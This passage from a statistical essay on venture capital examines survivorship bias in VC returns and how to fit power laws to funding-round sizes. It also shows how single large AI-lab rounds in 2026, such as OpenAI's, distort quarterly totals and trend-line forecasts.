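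To correct for this, Cochrane modelled each company's value in three-month steps. He assumed that growth was lognormal, that the chance of a new financing rose with value, and that companies with very low values could fail. He then chose the parameters that made the recorded history most likely. The estimates depended mainly on the ages at which companies exited. If typical growth had been very high, nearly all of them would have listed within a few years, but they exited slowly. The correction lowered his estimate of the mean log return from 108% to 15% a year, and of the average return from 698% to 59%. The 59% is still high because large swings raise the average even when the typical company doesn't grow. For example, if log returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100%, the average return is 65%.

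Cochrane's correction for missing companies doesn't establish the shape of the tail, because he assumed lognormal growth. The correction probably affects the average return more than the tail exponent, since almost all 100x winners are recorded and the missing companies are mostly mediocre ones and failures.

Lognormal growth produces a power-law tail if companies leave at random, as in Reaction Wheel's formula. In Cochrane's model, a company that has grown a great deal is very likely to leave soon, which cuts the tail short. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how long successful companies stay private, and this has changed. According to USVC, a venture fund that AngelList's asset-management arm sells to the public, the median age at listing was 6 years in 1980 and 13 in 2024.

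### Picking winners and avoiding losses

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) tested whether venture investors hold more outliers than chance would predict, using Crunchbase records on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. For each investor, the study built 1,000 random portfolios of the same size by replacing every company with one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios contained no more high multiples than the random ones, and even the best investors did no better than the top of a random ranking. The only visible difference was that portfolios in which no company raised money again were about two percentage points less common among the real ones.

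Knicker and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that individual managers lack skill. With so few observations at the top, a modest edge would be hard to detect. Their "multiple" is also unusual. They had no valuations, so they divided the amount a company raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one, and recorded a zero if no round followed within three years.

*Three Levers That Drive VC Returns*, a post on the CFA Institute's blog (2026), argues that investors worry too much about outliers. Its example is a portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each, of which 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8x, ten return 5x, four return 18x and one returns 50x. According to the post, a 10% improvement in avoiding losses or in the entry price raises after-tax returns by 10% to 12%, while a 10% better chance of the 50x outcome raises the gross return by about 2%.

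The listed outcomes add up to $217 million, not the $260 million in the post, and the ranking depends on what counts as the tail. If the tail includes the four 18x investments, it returns $122 million, and 10% more of it adds $12.2 million. Turning six of the sixty failures into 1.8x returns adds $10.8 million, which is about the same before tax. Paying less scales up every outcome, but only if the investor can get the same company for less. In the more than 6,000 seed financings that Othman examined in 2025, 10x winners were no more common among cheap deals than among expensive ones, which suggests that cheaper companies are usually weaker.

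The post may still be right about where an investor should put effort, but a forecast of the total has to account for the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Whether the 50x outcome happens changes the example portfolio's proceeds by 23%, ten times the effect of a 10% change in its probability.

### Weaknesses in the data

Many of the multiples are paper valuations. AngelList marks an investment to the company's latest priced round, and its figures leave out liquidation preferences, the contract terms that entitle some investors to be paid first. If that round valued the company too highly, the recorded multiple stays too high until the next round or exit. PitchBook (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the gap between value created on paper and value realized in exits was widening. One remedy is to wait for companies to exit. Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Return to Venture Capital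 in the Aggregate*, followed 17,242 companies that had first raised money between 1980 and 2006 until they exited or until 2018, and found that investors as a group earned 22% a year. The drawback is that even the newest company in such a sample started long before the AI boom.

Paper valuations also move together. Othman (2026), in *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?*, tracked almost 1,500 seed investments made from 2015 to 2017 and found that the previous two months strongly predicted each month's change in their combined value. He estimated that only about 23% of a typical monthly movement was new information. A boom therefore lifts many multiples at once, so 1,808 valuations from a single date provide less evidence than 1,808 independent ones would. The sample also lacks Anthropic, which Othman listed among the companies that now make up a huge part of the remaining value on AngelList.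 An exponent estimated without the largest outcomes can easily be too high.

Survivorship bias affects other databases more. In a 2025 post, Othman criticised PitchBook for adding a company's early rounds only after the company became visible, so the seed rounds of obscure failures never enter the data. PitchBook had found that more than 50% of the most expensive seed deals went on to a Series A, against under 30% of the others. AngelList records deals as they happen, and in its data 54.9% of the expensive deals later rose in price by at least 10%, against 48.5% of the rest. This gap is much smaller, but the comparison is inexact because the two measures differ. Knicker and colleagues rely on publicly announced rounds and warn that their data probably miss failures too.

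Returns also have an upper limit. Farina and colleagues, who work at the venture firm Moonfire, assume a density exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35x. They put the largest returns of the past two decades at between 50x and 1,000x, with one early investment in Google at perhaps 20,000x. The table shows the average multiple their two assumptions imply if every return above a cap is counted as equal to the cap.

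| Largest possible multiple | Average multiple |
| --- | --- |
| No limit | 7.4x |
| 20,000x | 3.3x |
| 1,000x | 2.6x |
| 50x | 1.9x |

When returns are not capped, more than half of the average return comes from returns larger than any on record. A cap also changes the advice on how many investments to make. In the simulations by Farina and colleagues, a fund whose returns were capped at 50x per investment had its best chance of doubling its money with about 40 investments, and adding more lowered that chance. Without the cap, adding more kept raising it.

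AngelList has a commercial interest in the conclusion that investors should buy broadly. The paper on 10,665 portfolios also reported that investors in AngelList's own Access Fund, which spread money across many startups and typically required at least $125,000, did better than those outside it. USVC, which has a $500 minimum, cites the power law as a reason for broad exposure, though it describes itself as "not an index fund". This commercial interest doesn't make the estimates wrong, and Othman has published results that weaken the case for buying everything, including the finite mean. Still, an independent estimate of the exponent would help, and Farina and colleagues at a venture firm aren't fully independent either.

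### From returns to round sizes

Returns and round sizes are different variables, but there is a reasonable argument that they have the same tail index. A round's size equals the company's valuation after the round multiplied by the share sold, so if companies sell about the same share whatever their valuation, round sizes have the same tail index as valuations. If investors also pay broadly similar prices at the start, return multiples have that index too. Reaction Wheel makes nearly this assumption when it lists exponents for returns, valuations and revenues together.

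Money tends to follow expected winners. As Cochrane observed, good news about a company raises both its value and its need for new financing. Walker (2026), in *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, compared sectors across 1,346 American seed rounds and found that AI companies were extreme outliers in both valuation and round size. A growing company also tends to need more capital at each step. In Knicker and colleagues' data, the next round was on average 1.78 times the size of the current one, even counting companies that raised nothing further as zeros. Most ratios were near or below one, and a few were around ten.

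The connection between valuations and round sizes weakens for the largest deals, which matter most for the totals. OpenAI's $122 billion round was 14% of its valuation after the deal, while Anthropic's $65 billion round was 7%. If the share sold tends to fall as companies grow, round sizes have a thinner tail than valuations. For example, if a tenfold rise in valuation brought only a fivefold rise in round size, a tail index of 1.3 for valuations would become about 1.9 for rounds. A round ten times larger than another would then be about 70 times rarer, instead of 20 times.

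Capital needs also vary for reasons unrelated to returns. A software company that funds its growth from sales can make its seed investors rich without ever raising a billion-dollar round. Knicker and colleagues would record a zero for it if it stopped raising money. An AI laboratory has to buy computing capacity long before it knows whether the investment will pay off. Some of its investors, such as Amazon and Nvidia, are also its suppliers.

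The largest multiples also come from early investments, while the largest rounds come late in a company's life. In his 2019 interview, Othman said a missed Series D might have returned 5x, whereas a missed seed deal might have returned 5,000x. Someone who bought into Anthropic's May round at a valuation of $965 billion would need the company to be worth $9.65 trillion to make 10x, before any dilution from later share sales. Cambridge Associates' *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* found that in every year since 1995, seed and early-stage investments produced most of the gains among that year's top 100 investments, even though late-stage investors had more money. AngelList's 1,808 investments were all made before Series C, so they leave out nearly all the kinds of round that now dominate the totals.

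Anthropic's listing in November put a market price on its early investors' returns and ended its series of private rounds. Tail estimates based on returns include changes in a company's value after it lists, while those based on private round sizes include only the rounds before the listing. How long companies stay private affects both estimates. If many companies listed early, there could be fewer very large private rounds even if returns stayed just as skewed.

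Applying AngelList's figure of 2.3 to rounds above $100 million assumes that gains on early-stage investments, many of them unrealized in June 2019, have the same tail as the sizes of AI laboratories' funding rounds in 2026. Forecasters can test this assumption directly, because the sizes of several hundred megadeals a quarter are available.

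## Fitting a power law to deal sizes

The formula for a tail index gives a number for any list of amounts, whether or not they follow a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the standard procedure for checking whether that number is meaningful. The analyst chooses the threshold where the power law begins, estimates the exponent above it, tests the fit against synthetic data, and checks whether another curve fits as well. The paper uses α for the density exponent, so the figures below are one lower than the paper's.

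### Why a straight line is not enough

Many analysts skip all this and use a chart. They plot the share of rounds larger than x against x, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Under a power law, this plot is a straight line with slope −α, so if they see a line, they can fit it by least squares and get α from the slope.

Other distributions also look straight on such a chart. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight, even though the exponential has no heavy tail.

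The slope can also be badly wrong. In one test, lines were fitted to two histograms of 10,000 values generated from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. The fits gave indices of 0.39 and 0.19, both of which imply an infinite mean, although the true mean was finite. The regression put the error on the second estimate at only 0.02, far too small to reveal the problem. Lines fitted to the cumulative share gave much closer estimates, about 1.48 and 1.49, but their error figures were still far too small.

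A high R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, does not show that deal sizes follow a power law. On a log-log chart of rank against size, the five largest US rounds of the first quarter of 2026 give an R² of 0.96, but the evenly spaced amounts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which are not heavy-tailed, still give 0.81. Size always falls as rank rises in a sorted list, so a fitted line almost always has a high R².

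### Choosing the threshold and estimating the exponent

Few quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values, so the fit needs a threshold. A threshold set too low includes ordinary deals that follow some other curve, and one set too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each observed value as the threshold and fit a power law above it. They keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap between the actual share of observations beyond each size and the share that the fitted curve implies.

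In simulations, estimates worsened quickly as the threshold dropped below the true value and slowly as it rose above it, so it is safer to set the threshold too high than too low. Finding the threshold reliably took about 1,000 observations above it. PitchBook's $100 million cutoff for megadeals is a convention, and there is no reason to expect a power law to start there.

A cruder practice in finance is to keep only the largest √n observations, or the largest tenth. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) counted 4,594 US deals in the first quarter, so the first rule would keep 68 deals and the second 459.

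The next step is maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n rounds above a threshold m, the logarithm of that probability is

n × ln α − α × [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

plus terms that don't involve α. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

This is the Hill estimator. It is one divided by the average logarithm of how many times larger than the threshold the rounds are. Its standard error is approximately

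α / √n

where n is the number of exceedances, the observations above the threshold. The other few thousand deals in the quarter add nothing to the precision.

*Scaling properties of extreme price fluctuations in Bitcoin markets* (Begušić, Kostanjčar and colleagues, 2018) applied the estimator to price changes computed from more than 80 million trades. Most of the estimated exponents fell between 2 and 2.5, with standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.12 for the shortest intervals. But the estimate for one-minute price falls on one exchange was 2.08 with a standard error of 0.11, too close to 2 to settle whether the variance is finite.

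For round sizes, the important boundary is a tail index of 1, at or below which the mean is infinite. A forecaster typically needs about 70 rounds above the threshold for a 95% interval to exclude 1 if the true index is 1.3, and about 460 if it is 1.1.

### Testing the fit and the alternatives

The third step compares the real data with artificial data known to follow a power law. The analyst generates many artificial samples, drawing values above the threshold from the fitted curve and values below it from the real data. The analyst then estimates a new threshold and exponent for each sample and calculates its KS distance. The p-value is the share of artificial samples with a larger KS distance than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or lower. About 2,500 samples give a p-value accurate to two decimal places.

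Refitting every sample matters because the exponent was estimated from the same data used in the test. Ordinary KS tables apply only when the curve was fixed in advance. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* provides a replacement table, built from 10,000 simulated power-law samples at each sample size.

Passing the test is only weak evidence for a power law when there are few observations. With 100 values or fewer, Clauset and colleagues could not, on average, reject the power law even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

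The last step is a likelihood ratio test. The analyst calculates the probability of the data under the best-fitting power law and under the best-fitting rival curve, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and checks whether it is further from zero than chance would explain. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive.

For deal sizes, the main alternative to a power law is the lognormal, which can match a power law arbitrarily closely above a threshold if its spread is wide enough. The other is a truncated power law, which multiplies the density by e^(−λx) so that sizes far above 1/λ become extremely rare. Funding rounds must have some cutoff like this because money is finite. A pure power law is the special case where λ is zero, so the truncated version always fits at least as well, and the test has to establish that the improvement is more than chance.

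Clauset and colleagues ran the procedure on 24 datasets that people had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the synthetic-data test, but the case for a power law over every alternative was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The researchers could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web. The truncated power law fit clearly better than the pure one in nearly a dozen.

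### Published fits

There appears to be no published power-law fit to the sizes of individual funding rounds. The closest evidence is about other amounts of money.

One of the 24 datasets was the net worth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003. The fitted tail index was 1.3, the same as Othman's estimate for AngelList returns, and 302 people were above the threshold of $900 million. The power law clearly failed the test, but the lognormal fitted no better. *An empirical study of the tails of mutual fund size* (2010) found that fund sizes are much closer to a lognormal than to a power law. It explains that random growth, entry and exit would eventually produce a power law, but only over a very long time. If deal sizes arise in a similar way, they may still be far from a power law, because the market has changed so much since 2023.

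*Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022) summarizes a study by Crawford and colleagues that reported power laws for 48 of 49 variables, including financial resources, in a sample of 12,000 new and fast-growing firms. These variables describe firms rather than individual deals, and a firm's financial resources may come from several funding rounds or from none.

*Power-law distributions and Venture Capital Investors' Behaviour* (Giuliani, 2022), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, applied the Clauset procedure to Crunchbase data on the total funding of startups founded between 2005 and 2020 that had already been sold or listed. In most of the 12 samples, the tests favored neither the power law nor the lognormal. In two, they ruled out the power law but not the lognormal. Giuliani had to leave out 1,704 of the 8,668 startups with deal records because at least one round was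 missing.

Giuliani also misread the exponents in concluding that the American sample is more prone to extreme values. Above their respective thresholds, the density exponent was 1.99 for European startups with European investors and 2.58 for American startups with American investors. A higher exponent means a thinner tail, so the European sample has the heavier tail beyond its threshold, with a tail index of 0.99 against 1.58. The American threshold was much higher, at $90 million against $7.8 million, which is a better reason to expect larger American totals.

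### Five rounds from the first quarter of 2026

GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) lists the five largest US rounds of the quarter. With the smallest, $7 billion, as the threshold, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

| Company | Round ($ billion) | ln(size / 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 122 | 2.86 |
| Anthropic | 30 | 1.46 |
| xAI | 20 | 1.05 |
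| Waymo | 16 | 0.83 |
| Databricks | 7 | 0 |

The logarithms add up to 6.19. Four rounds exceed the threshold, so α is 4 / 6.19, or about 0.65, with a standard error of 0.65 / √4, or about 0.32. Databricks' round doesn't count as one of the four because it set the threshold. Including it would raise α to 0.81.

The estimate changes with choices that a reasonable analyst could make either way.

| Choice | Exceedances used | α | Standard error |
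| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of $7 billion | 4 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Threshold of $16 billion | 3 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI at the $47 billion paid around closing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI left out | 3 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI counted only as "more than $30 billion" | 4 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Leaving OpenAI out biases the result, because every sample has a largest value and removing it makes any tail look thinner. The last row is a fairer check because it keeps the round but ignores its exact size, and the estimate hardly changes. OpenAI's round is therefore about as large as we would expect from a power law fitted to the other four.

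The standard error is misleading with so few observations. Clauset and colleagues give exact results for small samples. With four exceedances, the Hill estimate averages a third more than the true index, and its standard deviation is 0.94 times the true index, compared with 0.5 times under the usual standard error formula. Correcting for the bias lowers the estimate from 0.65 to about 0.48. An exact 95% interval for the index runs from 0.18 to 1.42.

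The five rounds are still evidence against a tail index of 2.3, the value in the earlier example of a misread exponent. With that index, an estimate as low as 0.65 would come up about once in 2,500 samples. The lognormal matched earlier to CB Insights' data also does badly. Under it, the four large amounts are about 65 times less likely than under a power law with an index of 1.3. But a lognormal with a wider spread would close that gap, so the five rounds can't identify the type of curve. They also can't show whether the mean is finite, since the interval for the tail index extends well to both sides of 1.

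A sample chosen because it contains a record deal will also tend to produce a low index, and the first quarter of 2026 attracts attention because it contained the largest private round ever.

Crunchbase counted 14 companies with billion-dollar rounds in the first quarter and 27 in the third. If it recorded the five largest first-quarter rounds at the amounts above, the logarithms of their ratios to a $1 billion threshold add up to 15.9, so the estimated index for all 14 can't be more than 0.88. In the third quarter, the two largest rounds were $5 billion each and all 27 companies raised about $53 billion. The estimated index is lowest if the other 25 raised equal amounts, and it is then 1.6. The estimates for the two quarters therefore differ by at least 0.7, nearly twice the standard error of the difference. Either the shape of the tail changed within six months, or one exceptionally large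 round dominated the first estimate.

### Where deal sizes break the assumptions

The standard error is valid only if the rounds are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and funding rounds aren't.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Databricks closed at least eight billion-dollar rounds between them from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI's $40 billion and Databricks' $4 billion rounds among the deals that dominated 2025, and both companies were in the top five again a few months later. A company's next round depends heavily on its last one, so these rounds are not independent. In the extreme case where the eight rounds carry only as much information as three independent ones, the true standard error is about 1.6 times the reported one. A simple remedy is to estimate the error by resampling companies, each with all its rounds, instead of individual rounds.

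Deal sizes also grow over time. The PitchBook-NVCA monitor reports that the median Series A round rose from $7.5 million in 2020 to $19.6 million in early 2026, while the median Series C rose from $35 million to $75 million. Multiplying all sizes by the same factor leaves the index unchanged if they follow a pure power law, but changes the estimate above a fixed threshold if they are lognormal. With the lognormal matched to CB Insights' data and a threshold of $100 million, a large sample gives a Hill estimate of about 1.28, which falls to about 1.14 if every round doubles in size. An analyst would report a heavier tail when only the price level had changed. Dividing each round by the median of its year and stage before pooling would remove much of this effect.

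The distribution may also be changing shape. Hathaway, in *The 1% (of VC)*, found that the largest 5% of US deals accounted for more than half of venture dollars, about twice their share a decade and a half earlier. If all deals followed a single power law, which is a rough simplification, the index would have fallen from about 1.9 to 1.3.

Undisclosed amounts are common, but they distort the fit less than one might expect. CB Insights' figures for the first nine months of 2026 imply that about four in ten deals had no published size. Missing small rounds don't affect the Hill estimator, which ignores everything below the threshold. The late additions to KPMG's counts were also mostly small. Differences in disclosure among the large rounds would bias the estimate. For example, if a company that raises $110 million is less likely to disclose the amount than one that raises $2 billion, the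 estimated index will be too low.

Companies also favor round numbers, and $100 million is one of the most popular announcement sizes. If the threshold is exactly $100 million, each deal of that size adds one to the count and nothing to the sum of logarithms, which pushes α up. For whole-number data, Clauset and colleagues subtract half a unit from the threshold in the formula. If companies round to the nearest $10 million, the equivalent is to use $95 million instead of $100 million. That would lower an estimate of 1.30 to 1.22, slightly more than the standard error of 0.075 from a full quarter of 299 megadeals. Repeating the fit with thresholds on either side of each popular amount would show how much the estimate depends on deals at those amounts.

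### Why estimates tend to be too high

Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, argues that even an unbiased estimate of α makes the tail too thin. The error comes from using a single value of α when the true value is uncertain. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.6. A forecaster who uses the average, 1.3, gives a megadeal a 1 in 8,000 chance of exceeding $100 billion. The chance is 1 in 1,000 if α is 1.0 and about 1 in 63,000 if it is 1.6, so the average of the two chances is about 1 in 2,000, four times the forecaster's estimate.

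The larger the deal size being forecast, the more its probability depends on the lowest candidate value of α. Taleb shows that in the limit the tail behaves as if α were the lowest possible value, however improbable that value is. For example, suppose there is a 95% chance that α is 1.3 and a 5% chance that it is 0.65, the estimate from the five rounds. The chance that a megadeal exceeds $100 billion is then about 1 in 1,500, and more than four-fifths of that chance comes from the 5% possibility. The chance of exceeding $1 billion is only about a sixth higher than if α were known to be 1.3.

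Taleb also says that the asymptotic exponent therefore needs no estimation, but this part of the argument is less useful to a forecaster. The "lowest possible" exponent depends on which values the forecaster is willing to consider, and data can't determine that. Deal sizes also never reach the asymptotic limit, because investors run out of money first. Taleb advises limiting exposure to the tail, which is an option for investors but not for someone forecasting next year's total. Still, averaging the forecast over a range of α values is easy and clearly better than using a single one.

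The small-sample bias in the Hill estimator is in the same direction, but it shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With 50 deals above the cutoff, it is about 2% of the tail index. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 as a rule of thumb for a reliable exponent, but warn that samples of that size can't rule out other distributions.

Crunchbase's quarterly counts of companies raising billion-dollar rounds add up to 57 for the first three quarters of 2026, which barely passes that mark, and some companies are counted more than once. Collecting the 1,000 megadeals needed to locate the threshold would take more than nine months at the third-quarter rate. A longer window reduces the sampling error but mixes quarters whose tails look very different. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible model for amounts above a threshold, involves the same trade-off.

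## What one large deal does to a total and its trend

A heavy tail makes record rounds more likely. It also changes how a total of several thousand rounds behaves, which makes the usual methods of fitting a trend to a series of totals less reliable. OpenAI's $122 billion round in the first quarter of 2026 is a useful test case because KPMG has since published two more quarters of data to compare with the trend.

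### The single big jump

Suppose two megadeals together raise $20 billion, and megadeals follow the power law used earlier for illustration, with a minimum of $100 million and a tail index of 1.3. A split of $19.9 billion and $100 million is then about 8,000 times as likely as two rounds of $10 billion. Under a bell curve, the even split would be more likely. Taleb (2020) draws the same contrast between height and wealth in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. Two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely to be 2.05 metres each, but two people with a combined wealth of $36 million most likely include one who owns nearly all of it.

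Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for N independent amounts from the same heavy-tailed distribution. When X is large,

P(x₁ + … + x_N > X) ≈ P(largest of x₁, …, x_N > X)

The right-hand side is easy to calculate. The largest amount stays below X only if all N amounts do, so its chance of exceeding X is 1 − (1 − P(x > X))^N. When amounts above X are rare, this is close to N × P(x > X), the number of deals times the chance that a given deal exceeds X. In a numerical check by Vezzani and colleagues, the approximation worked even for sums not far above the most common value. The principle holds for both the lognormal and a power law.

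The table applies it to a quarter with 299 megadeals, the number CB Insights counted in the third quarter of 2026. It compares several ways very large rounds could total $100 billion in such a quarter.

| Source of the $100 billion | Chance in a given quarter |
| --- | --- |
| One round of $100 billion or more | 3.7% |
| Two rounds of $50 billion or more | 0.4% |
| Five rounds of $20 billion or more | 1 in 59,000 |
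| Ten rounds of $10 billion or more | 1 in 125 million |

The first quarter of 2026 only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's round was the big jump, but three other rounds of more than $10 billion closed in the same quarter. Under the same assumptions, a quarter has 0.75 rounds of that size on average, and only about 0.7% of quarters have four or more. The large rounds therefore came in a cluster, probably because competing AI companies were paying for computing capacity at the same time. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* and *The principle of a single big jump* both extend the result beyond independent amounts, the latter to steps that depend on a shared background process. The principle still holds in a boom that affects every deal, but the probabilities in the table become unreliable.

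Investors have limited money, which must cap the size of a round, though nobody knows where the cap lies. Vezzani and colleagues also study a similar limit, on particles that move at a fixed speed and so can travel only so far in a given time. The biggest step still determines a particle's chance of travelling far, until that chance drops to zero at the limit.

### How large a share the largest deal should have

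Dividing the largest deal by the total gives the maximum-to-sum ratio, a simple check for heavy tails. Earlier results surveyed in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) show that this ratio shrinks to zero as the number of deals grows if and only if the mean deal size is finite. When the tail index α is below 1, the largest deal keeps a substantial share however many deals there are, and the total divided by the largest deal averages 1 / (1 − α). Nguyen also shows that a lower index always means a larger share for the largest deal, in a precise statistical sense.

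KPMG counted 8,464 deals in the first quarter of 2026. If the sizes of all these deals followed a power law with an index of 1.3, the largest would typically account for about 4% of the total. OpenAI's deal accounted for 37%. A share that large would occur in about 2% of quarters, or once in 12 years. This is only an illustration, because the index comes from AngelList's venture returns. The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under the lognormal matched earlier to CB Insights' data, the largest deal would typically account for about 3% of the total, and a share of 37% would occur about once in 3,000 quarters.

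A 2% event is not very surprising by itself, because KPMG's series goes back to the start of 2020 and there was about a 40% chance that at least one of those 25 quarters would contain such a deal. In the following quarter, Anthropic's $65 billion was 29% of the total, which would occur in about 3.5% of quarters. Two such quarters in a row are harder to explain, since they would happen about once in 1,300 tries if the quarters were independent.

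One explanation is that the tail is heavier than an index of 1.3 implies. The five largest US rounds of the first quarter gave an index of about 0.65, at which the total should average 2.9 times the largest deal, and the actual ratio was 2.7. In the third quarter, however, the total was 32 times the largest deal by Crunchbase's count and 19 times by CB Insights'. With an index of 0.65, a ratio of 19 or more would occur in only about one quarter in 8,000. The third-quarter ratios fit an index of 1.3 well.

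No single tail index fits all three quarters, so the OpenAI and Anthropic rounds more plausibly form a separate population. Most companies' rounds can then follow one fairly stable distribution, while a few companies raise amounts that depend on their own plans for computing capacity. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two companies and two quarters, but otherwise the tail would have had to change shape twice in nine months.

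Statisticians often plot the ratio as a running figure, adding observations in date order. In 2025, the largest deal was OpenAI's round of about $40 billion, 8% of that year's total of $508.2 billion. Adding the next three quarters gives these figures, all from KPMG's data.

| Deals from the start of 2025 to the end of | Total ($ billion) | Largest deal's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 508 | 8% |
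| Q1 2026 | 841 | 15% |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069 | 11% |
| Q3 2026 | 1,239 | 10% |

If the mean is finite, the largest observation's share of the total should eventually fall towards zero, but this can take a very long time. An earlier paper by Cirillo and Taleb had used this ratio as evidence that the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics have an extremely heavy tail. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, tested that evidence by simulating ten samples of the same size from a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. The simulated ratios fell as the samples grew but did not reach zero, and they looked just like the ratio for the real epidemics. A high ratio therefore shows that one observation has dominated so far, but it can't show whether the mean is infinite.

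Formulas such as 1 / (1 − α) assume that deals are independent, but funding rounds are not. Matsui, Mikosch and Wintenberger (2026), in *Moments for self-normalized partial sums*, study sequences with a tail index below 2 in which extreme values may cluster. For some of these sequences, certain moments (averages of powers) of the limiting ratios are infinite.

### Why the average settles slowly

When amounts have a finite variance, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many deals halve the error. When the tail index is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to

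n^−(1 − 1/α)

For an index of 1.3, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of deals raised to the power −0.23, so halving it takes about 20 times as many deals. If one quarter has 8,464 deals, collecting that many would take about five years of worldwide deals at the 2026 pace. The market of 2021 was very different from that of 2026, so the extra data would come from a different distribution.

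Taleb gives a more extreme case. For the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of people own four-fifths of the land, it takes about 100 billion observations to get an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve. In a distribution like that, 92% of observations lie below the true mean, compared with about 85% when the tail index is 1.3. A sample's average is usually too low because most samples contain too few of the rare large values, but when one does appear, it can make the average far too high. Taleb recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the mean from it. That works better than averaging only if the index is reliable, and for funding rounds it isn't yet.

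### Large firms and the whole economy

Economists have found something similar in national output. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) argues that when company sizes have a heavy tail, shocks to individual companies can cause booms and recessions. Economists had long assumed that such shocks cancel out, so that only shocks affecting everyone matter. In an economy of a million equally sized companies, with each one's output varying independently by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 0.012%. If sizes instead follow a power law with an index near 1, total output varies by something like 1%, because the variation shrinks with the logarithm of the number of companies rather than its square root.

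Gabaix tested the idea on the 100 largest US companies. He measured how far each company's productivity growth differed from the group's average, weighted the differences by sales, and compared the result with the growth of the whole economy. These company-specific movements accounted for about one-third of the variation in output growth. The method's weakness is that subtracting the average doesn't fully remove a common shock, such as a change in oil prices, if the largest companies react to it more strongly than the others. The part that remains then looks specific to a company.

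The same arithmetic applies to venture totals. Dividing one by the sum of the deals' squared shares of the total gives the number of equal deals that would make the total equally uncertain. For the first quarter of 2026, the squares add up to 0.151, nearly all of it from OpenAI, so the 8,464 deals were equivalent to between six and seven equal ones. In the third quarter, the 27 companies that Crunchbase counted with billion-dollar rounds raised about $53 billion of its $159 billion total, including two rounds of $5 billion. The equivalent number of deals was therefore no more than about 200. Even then, the other several thousand deals did little to reduce the uncertainty, and a forecaster learns more from one large company's plans than from a survey of a thousand small companies.

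### A trend line through four quarters

Anyone who wanted to predict the third quarter of 2026 could have started in April with KPMG's four most recent quarterly totals. These were $112.0 billion, $120.7 billion, $128.6 billion and $330.9 billion, as KPMG first published or used them. The usual method for a growing series is to fit a straight line to the logarithms by least squares:

ln(total) = a + b × t

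Here t numbers the quarters from 1 to 4. The fitted slope b is 0.331, which means growth of 39% a quarter. Extending the line to t = 6 gives a forecast of $494 billion for the third quarter, but KPMG reported $170.9 billion.

The next table shows how the forecast changes with the data and the method.

| Data and method | Growth per quarter | Forecast for Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
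| The four totals above | 39% | 494 | +189% |
| OpenAI's round removed | 21% | 272 | +59% |
| Straight line in dollars | $66 billion | 406 | +137% |
| KPMG's April 2026 edition | 24% | 362 | +112% |
| KPMG's July 2026 edition | 35% | 454 | +166% |

Removing OpenAI's round nearly halves the forecast but still leaves it far too high. The remaining $208.9 billion includes Anthropic's, xAI's and Waymo's rounds, which together raised $66.6 billion, and the line treats them as growth that will continue. The two editions already differ in the first row because KPMG had moved money between the quarters of 2025. Its April edition put the second quarter of 2025 at $165.0 billion instead of $112.0 billion. That revision alone reduces the forecast by $132 billion, although the quarter ended nine months before the forecast.

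The last quarter has far more influence on the forecast than any other. The forecast for t = 6 is a weighted sum of the four logarithms:

ln(forecast) = 1.3 × ln(Q4) + 0.6 × ln(Q3) − 0.1 × ln(Q2) − 0.8 × ln(Q1)

If the last of the four quarters in the data were 10% higher, the forecast would rise by 13%, and if it were twice as high, the forecast would be 2.5 times as high. Statisticians call the pull of an observation on a fitted line its leverage, which is greatest at the ends of the series. OpenAI's round increased the last quarter by 58%, and therefore the forecast by 82%. If the round had come in the second or third quarter of 2025, it would have lowered the forecast or raised it by less.

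### Choosing where the line starts and ends

Four quarters are very few, but a longer series doesn't solve the problem. The next table uses only KPMG's April 2026 edition. Every line ends in the first quarter of 2026, and only the start changes.

| First quarter in the data | Growth per quarter | Forecast for Q3 2026 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2020 | 0.5% | 130 |
| Q4 2021 | 0.6% | 129 |
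| Q1 2024 | 13% | 261 |
| Q1 2025 | 25% | 371 |
| Q2 2025 | 24% | 362 |

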